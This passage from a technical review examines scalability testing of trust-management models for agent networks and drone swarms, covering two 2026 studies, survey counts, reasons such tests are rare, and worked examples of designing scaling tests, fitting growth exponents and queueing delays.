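Two recent studies report how long trust calculations took as the number of scored items grew. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) considers AI agents that run telephone networks using software tools from several vendors. When a tool loses trust, the tools that depend on it lose trust too. The penalty halves at each step and stops after three steps, so if a tool loses 18 points, the tools that depend directly on it lose 9 each.

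In simulation, computing one such cascade took 0.3 milliseconds with 30 tools, 1.1 with 100, 5.8 with 500 and 12.4 with 1,000. The time rose about as fast as the number of tools, although it should barely have changed. Each tool had 2.3 dependencies on average, so three steps should reach only about 20 tools, however many there are in total. The program probably searches the whole list of tools for those that depend on the one that failed. If so, storing a list of each tool's dependents would remove most of the growth.

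The number of notifications per event hardly rose, from 1.42 with 30 tools to 1.56 with 1,000. Sharma and colleagues also report that a warning takes about 55 to 59 milliseconds to reach another vendor, but they assumed the delays behind that figure instead of measuring them. They didn't test networks with more dependencies per tool, and they say that many simultaneous cascades and wide geographic distribution still need testing in real operation.

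Hariri and Fischer (2026), in *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems*, score the outputs of computers that calculate with physical materials, such as light or living cells. A nearby processor combines each output's confidence, noise, drift and age. This takes about 2 microseconds per output regardless of how many there are, so a million outputs take about 2 seconds. That time doesn't include the work of obtaining the four numbers. If the noise estimate needs repeated measurements, say 20, the work per output rises with the number of measurements.

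When the score is neither high nor low, a second computer compares the output with others for the same task by finding their median and rejecting the whole set if any value lies too far from it. Sorting N values to find the median takes time proportional to N log N, so a million values take about 2,000 times as long as a thousand. In the range that Hariri and Fischer tested, this check was still faster than averaging the outputs.

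As the number of sources grew, fewer sets passed the check, because one outlying value is enough to reject a set. If each source independently has a 1 percent chance of being too far from the median, about 90 percent of sets with ten sources pass, but only 37 percent of sets with 100 and almost none with 1,000. The check therefore became less useful before it became slow, which an engineer who measured only running time would miss. One alternative is to reject a set only when a given share of its sources disagree, but a few attackers could then stay in the set.

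Hariri and Fischer used synthetic outputs instead of real devices and didn't try to reduce communication. Neither study measured energy use or traffic on a real network, and neither included attackers who try to manipulate the scores. For a swarm, energy use and traffic are probably a larger burden than scoring time. At 2 microseconds a record, a processor could score 10,000 records in the 20 milliseconds that SEDA's simulations allow for a single radio hop.

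## Why scalability is seldom tested, and how to test it

Both 2026 studies timed their calculations at several sizes. This seems rare in research on trust, but the available surveys allow only a rough count.

### How often researchers test it

*A Survey of Trust Management for Internet of Things* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Dragoni, 2022) reviews 53 papers on trust between sensors, phones and other connected devices, and concludes that most of them ignored scalability in their experiments. The survey's tables don't show how many, because they record only whether a paper has experiments, and all but one paper does. Its written summaries mention a scalability test for three papers and a measurement of trust-evaluation time for two others. One of the three tested the storage of trust values, and another tested the blockchain that holds them. More papers may have tested scalability, since a short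 summary can easily leave out a test.

Shahariar and Phillips give more detail in their survey of vehicle networks, with tables listing what each paper analysed. The tables cover 47 models. The analyses of eight varied the number or density of vehicles, and two of those also measured computing overhead. Only one entry uses the word "scalability", and it describes a simulation in a 100-by-100-metre area.

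| | Internet of Things | Vehicle networks |
|---|---|---|
| Papers or models | 53 | 47 |
| Scalability tested, or number or density varied | 3 | 8 |
| Computing time or overhead measured | 2 | 2 |

These figures aren't estimates for the whole field, because Shahariar and Phillips left out models that resembled ones already in their tables, and at least one paper appears in both surveys.

An older review by Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, covers 71 papers on trust from three artificial intelligence conferences between 2002 and 2012. More than 80 percent of them relied on simulation. This makes the shortage of scalability tests harder to explain, because adding an agent to a simulation costs much less than buying another robot. But the figure doesn't show how many of the papers tested scalability, since a simulation can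 have ten agents or ten thousand.

Some fields do test scaling. Researchers simulated swarm attestation with up to a million devices, and Gu and colleagues reported how the number of states in their mission model grew with each added drone. In both cases, the computing resources required were part of the problem the researchers set out to solve. Scaling tests are scarce mainly for models that score agents on their conduct and on one another's recommendations.

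### Explanations with some evidence behind them

One explanation is that researchers judge trust models mainly by their accuracy. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013) found that most research concentrated on making scores more accurate. The two most common measures of success were the scores' accuracy and the average benefit to the agents that used them. The survey also repeats an earlier list of nine qualities of a good trust model. One is efficiency, meaning that the model can recalculate a score quickly, but none concerns how the computing resources it needs change as more agents join. A researcher who makes scores more accurate for 100 agents can therefore publish that result, and wouldn't strengthen it by reporting running times for 10,000.

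Some researchers also reuse the conditions of earlier tests. In *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems*, Lygizou and Kalles (2024) compared their model with an older one called FIRE, using 100 service providers and 500 consumers, as the tests of FIRE had. They kept those numbers in their 2025 paper for consistency. This is reasonable, because if they had changed the population as well as the model, they couldn't have told which change affected the results. But it also keeps the new tests the same size as the old ones. The 2024 paper calls for "larger-scale experiments", but by that it means 1,000 rounds instead of 500. This is only one team, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

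Some researchers expect a model to scale because its agents do their own calculations. Lygizou and Kalles argue that their model avoids the scaling problems that communication causes, because its agents don't exchange trust data. They say they haven't tested it with more agents or worked out how its running time and memory use grow.

Their argument is right about recommendations but leaves out radio traffic and memory. A consumer in their model broadcasts each request to every provider in range. If none serves it, the consumer lowers the quality it asks for and broadcasts again, up to five times in all. Each provider stores a separate trust value for each consumer and quality level. If all the agents are in range of one another, 100 providers and 500 consumers need up to 250,000 values, or 2,500 per provider. With ten times as many of both, they need up to 25 million, or 25,000 per provider.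 An ordinary computer can hold that many, so memory may not be a problem, but the broadcasts could still overload the radio.

### The ART testbed

The lack of a shared test platform may be another reason scalability is seldom tested. In 2005 Fullam and colleagues proposed the Agent Reputation and Trust testbed, or ART, as a standard simulation for comparing trust models. As Yu describes it, software agents appraise virtual works of art, delegate tasks to one another and earn virtual profits. Each agent has to decide whom to trust, which reputations to believe and how truthfully to share what it knows about others. Researchers held three ART contests at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, between 2006 and 2008.

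ART was designed mainly to test how well a model handles biased testimony, which is only one of the problems that trust researchers study. Yu and colleagues note that its designers did not claim it covered every condition of interest. In 2013, researchers were still building simulators to suit their own models.

Running times from two papers are hard to compare if they come from different simulators, computers and tasks, so a common platform could have encouraged scaling tests, though this is an inference. ART might not have helped, because profit measures whether an agent chose its partners well, and an agent could do well in a small contest with a method far too slow for 10,000 agents. FIRE's settings have also served as a small shared platform, but they kept the number of agents fixed.

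### Explanations that are mostly inference

Large physical swarms are expensive. A thousand drones would need a thousand batteries, a large site and people to recover the ones that crash. Bjerknes and Winfield never used more than ten robots. Cost probably explains why few researchers test trust scores on hundreds of real robots, but not why they keep the number of robots fixed in simulations.

Studies of operators' trust usually have no computing load to report, because the score comes from a questionnaire or a record of what people did. Larger swarms instead take more of the operator's attention. The rescue operator, who receives a report every 24 seconds from 50 drones, would receive one every 6 seconds from 200. A scaling test for an operator study would therefore increase the number of drones per person and record when people stop checking reports properly.

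Scalability may also go untested because researchers test trust models too little in general. Konsta and colleagues found that only 28 of the 53 papers they reviewed defined the attacks their models were meant to resist, and that few measured energy use. Researchers who did not define the attacks may have left out scalability tests for no particular reason.

### Designing a scaling test

The engineer should set her limits before she sees any results, or she may be tempted to accept whatever the method achieves. The limits depend on the task. Shahariar and Phillips point out that drivers who wait 30 to 45 seconds to find out whether a warning is true may pass the only junction where they could have turned off. Suppose each of the rescue drones must update its scores within 500 milliseconds. The engineer also sets limits for memory, radio traffic, battery use, the time to detect a malicious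 drone, and the shares of malicious drones missed and honest drones excluded.

She then varies five things:

| What to vary | Example values | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in the swarm | 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 | How fast each cost grows |
| Neighbours per drone | 5, 10, 20, 40 | Costs that depend on crowding |
| Checked reports per drone per minute | 1, 10, 100 | Whether the processor falls behind, or evidence arrives too slowly |
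| Drones replaced per round | 0, 2, 10, 30 percent | Whether scores keep up with newcomers |
| Malicious drones | 0, 1, 10, 25, 40 percent | Missed attackers and wrongful exclusions |

Testing every combination would take 1,200 settings. If she starts from one baseline and changes one factor at a time, she needs only 17. She can then add a few combinations that look dangerous, such as a large swarm with many newcomers. She should run each setting several times, because chance affects which drones meet.

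A tester should vary the size of the swarm separately from the number of neighbours each drone has, because a method can easily handle a larger swarm but fail when each drone has more neighbours. If 200 drones search four times the area that 50 did, each drone may still have ten neighbours. If they search the same area, each may have about forty.

Turnover can change which method is best. In simulations by Lygizou and Kalles, their model outperformed FIRE when up to 10 percent of providers changed each round, but FIRE did better at 30 percent. An engineer who tested only at 10 percent might choose the wrong model for a swarm that loses many drones.

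In each run she records time, memory, messages, energy, detection delay and accuracy, including the figures for the busiest drone and the slowest updates. She adds drones until the swarm reaches one of her limits, then reports that limit and the number of drones.

Detection delay can rule out a large swarm even when the calculation takes no time. Yu and colleagues give a formula for how many direct observations an agent needs before it can do without other agents' recommendations:

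N = ln(2 / (1 − c)) / (2e²)

Here e is the acceptable error and c is the required confidence. For an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, N is 185. If each drone checks ten reports a minute and divides its checks evenly among the others, it needs about 15 hours to make 185 observations of every other drone in a swarm of 50, and about 61 hours in a swarm of 200. If it scores only ten neighbours, it needs about three hours, still longer than most drones can fly. The drones would have to pool their records, accept a larger error or start with scores from earlier flights.

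### Measuring the growth exponent

Suppose the engineer measures how long one drone takes to update all its scores. It takes 12 milliseconds in a swarm of 50 and 190 milliseconds in a swarm of 200. If the time t grows as a power of the number of agents n, then

t = a × nᵇ

where a is a constant and b is the *growth exponent*. An exponent of 1 means linear growth, and an exponent of 2 means quadratic growth. Dividing one measurement by the other removes a:

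b = ln(190 / 12) / ln(200 / 50) = 2.76 / 1.39 ≈ 2

A swarm of 1,000 is five times as large as a swarm of 200, so an update should take 5², or 25, times as long:

190 ms × 25 = 4,750 ms = 4.75 seconds

The update time reaches the limit of 500 milliseconds at

n = 200 × √(500 / 190) ≈ 324 agents

The engineer shouldn't rely on this yet, because a power law can fit any two measurements exactly. If 8 milliseconds of each update is start-up time that doesn't depend on swarm size, the rest grows from 4 to 182 milliseconds, an exponent of about 2.75. An update with 1,000 agents would then take about 15 seconds instead of 4.75, and the limit would be near 287 agents. A third measurement, with 100 agents, can distinguish the two cases, because the simple power law predicts about 48 milliseconds and the version with start-up time predicts about 35.

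She can also compare the measured exponent with the one the algorithm implies. Yu and colleagues describe a method for filtering out biased testimony. Its running time grows in proportion to mn², where m is the number of agents to be scored and n is the number of testimonies about each. If every drone gives testimony about every other, both m and n grow with the swarm, so the exponent should approach 3. If she measures 2, the fastest-growing part of the calculation is probably still too small to notice, and extrapolating from that exponent would underestimate the time for a large swarm.

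These measurements have to come from the processor the drones will carry. A laptop ten times as fast would take 19 milliseconds with 200 agents and appear to reach the limit at about 1,026 agents. With an exponent of 2, a processor ten times as fast supports only about three times as many drones, but that is enough to make an unsuitable method look acceptable.

Simulating every drone on one computer can also be slow. If each drone's update takes 4.75 seconds, a computer that updates 1,000 drones one after another needs 79 minutes for each round. This may be another reason researchers simulate small populations. The engineer can avoid most of this work by running the trust program on one drone's processor while another computer simulates the messages from the rest of the swarm.

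### When the radio fills up

A growth exponent can be accurate over the sizes measured and still fail badly beyond them. Suppose all the drones share one radio channel that carries 1,000 messages a second, and each drone sends four trust messages a second. Fifty drones use 20 percent of the channel, and 250 use all of it. If messages arrive at random and wait in a single queue, and sending times vary around an average of 1 millisecond, the average delay in milliseconds is

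1 / (1 − the share of the channel in use)

The delays at 50 and 100 drones give a growth exponent of about 0.4, which suggests that delay will hardly be a problem:

| Drones | Channel in use | Delay predicted from 50 and 100 drones | Delay from the queue formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 1.25 ms | 1.25 ms |
| 100 | 40% | 1.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 200 | 80% | 2.2 ms | 5 ms |
| 240 | 96% | 2.4 ms | 25 ms |
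| 300 | 120% | 2.6 ms | Keeps growing |

With 300 drones, 1,200 messages arrive every second and the channel carries only 1,000. After a minute, 12,000 messages are waiting, and a new one takes about 12 seconds to get through. The processor could support 324 drones, but the channel is full at 250. A real channel may fill sooner, because drones that transmit at the same time must resend their messages. The engineer should measure how much of the channel is in use at each swarm size, and test close to the point where it fills up.

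Overload can also make the scores wrong. Yu and colleagues simulated 1,000 trustors choosing among 200 trustees, half of which did their work correctly 90 percent of the time. Each trustee could handle ten requests per step, so the 100 good ones could have served all 1,000 trustors if requests had been spread evenly. But the trustors usually chose the trustee with the highest score they knew of and counted late work as a failure. Requests piled up at the most popular trustees, whose scores fell because their work was late.

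The good trustees' scores fluctuated around 0.53 instead of 0.9. When trustees dropped requests that had passed their deadline and told the trustors, the average fell to 0.43, because the bad ratings arrived sooner.

The same could happen to drone 31 if every drone chose it as a relay because it had the best score. In a test with ten drones, it might deliver every message on time and keep its high score. With a hundred drones, it would deliver messages late and its score would fall, even though it was working properly.
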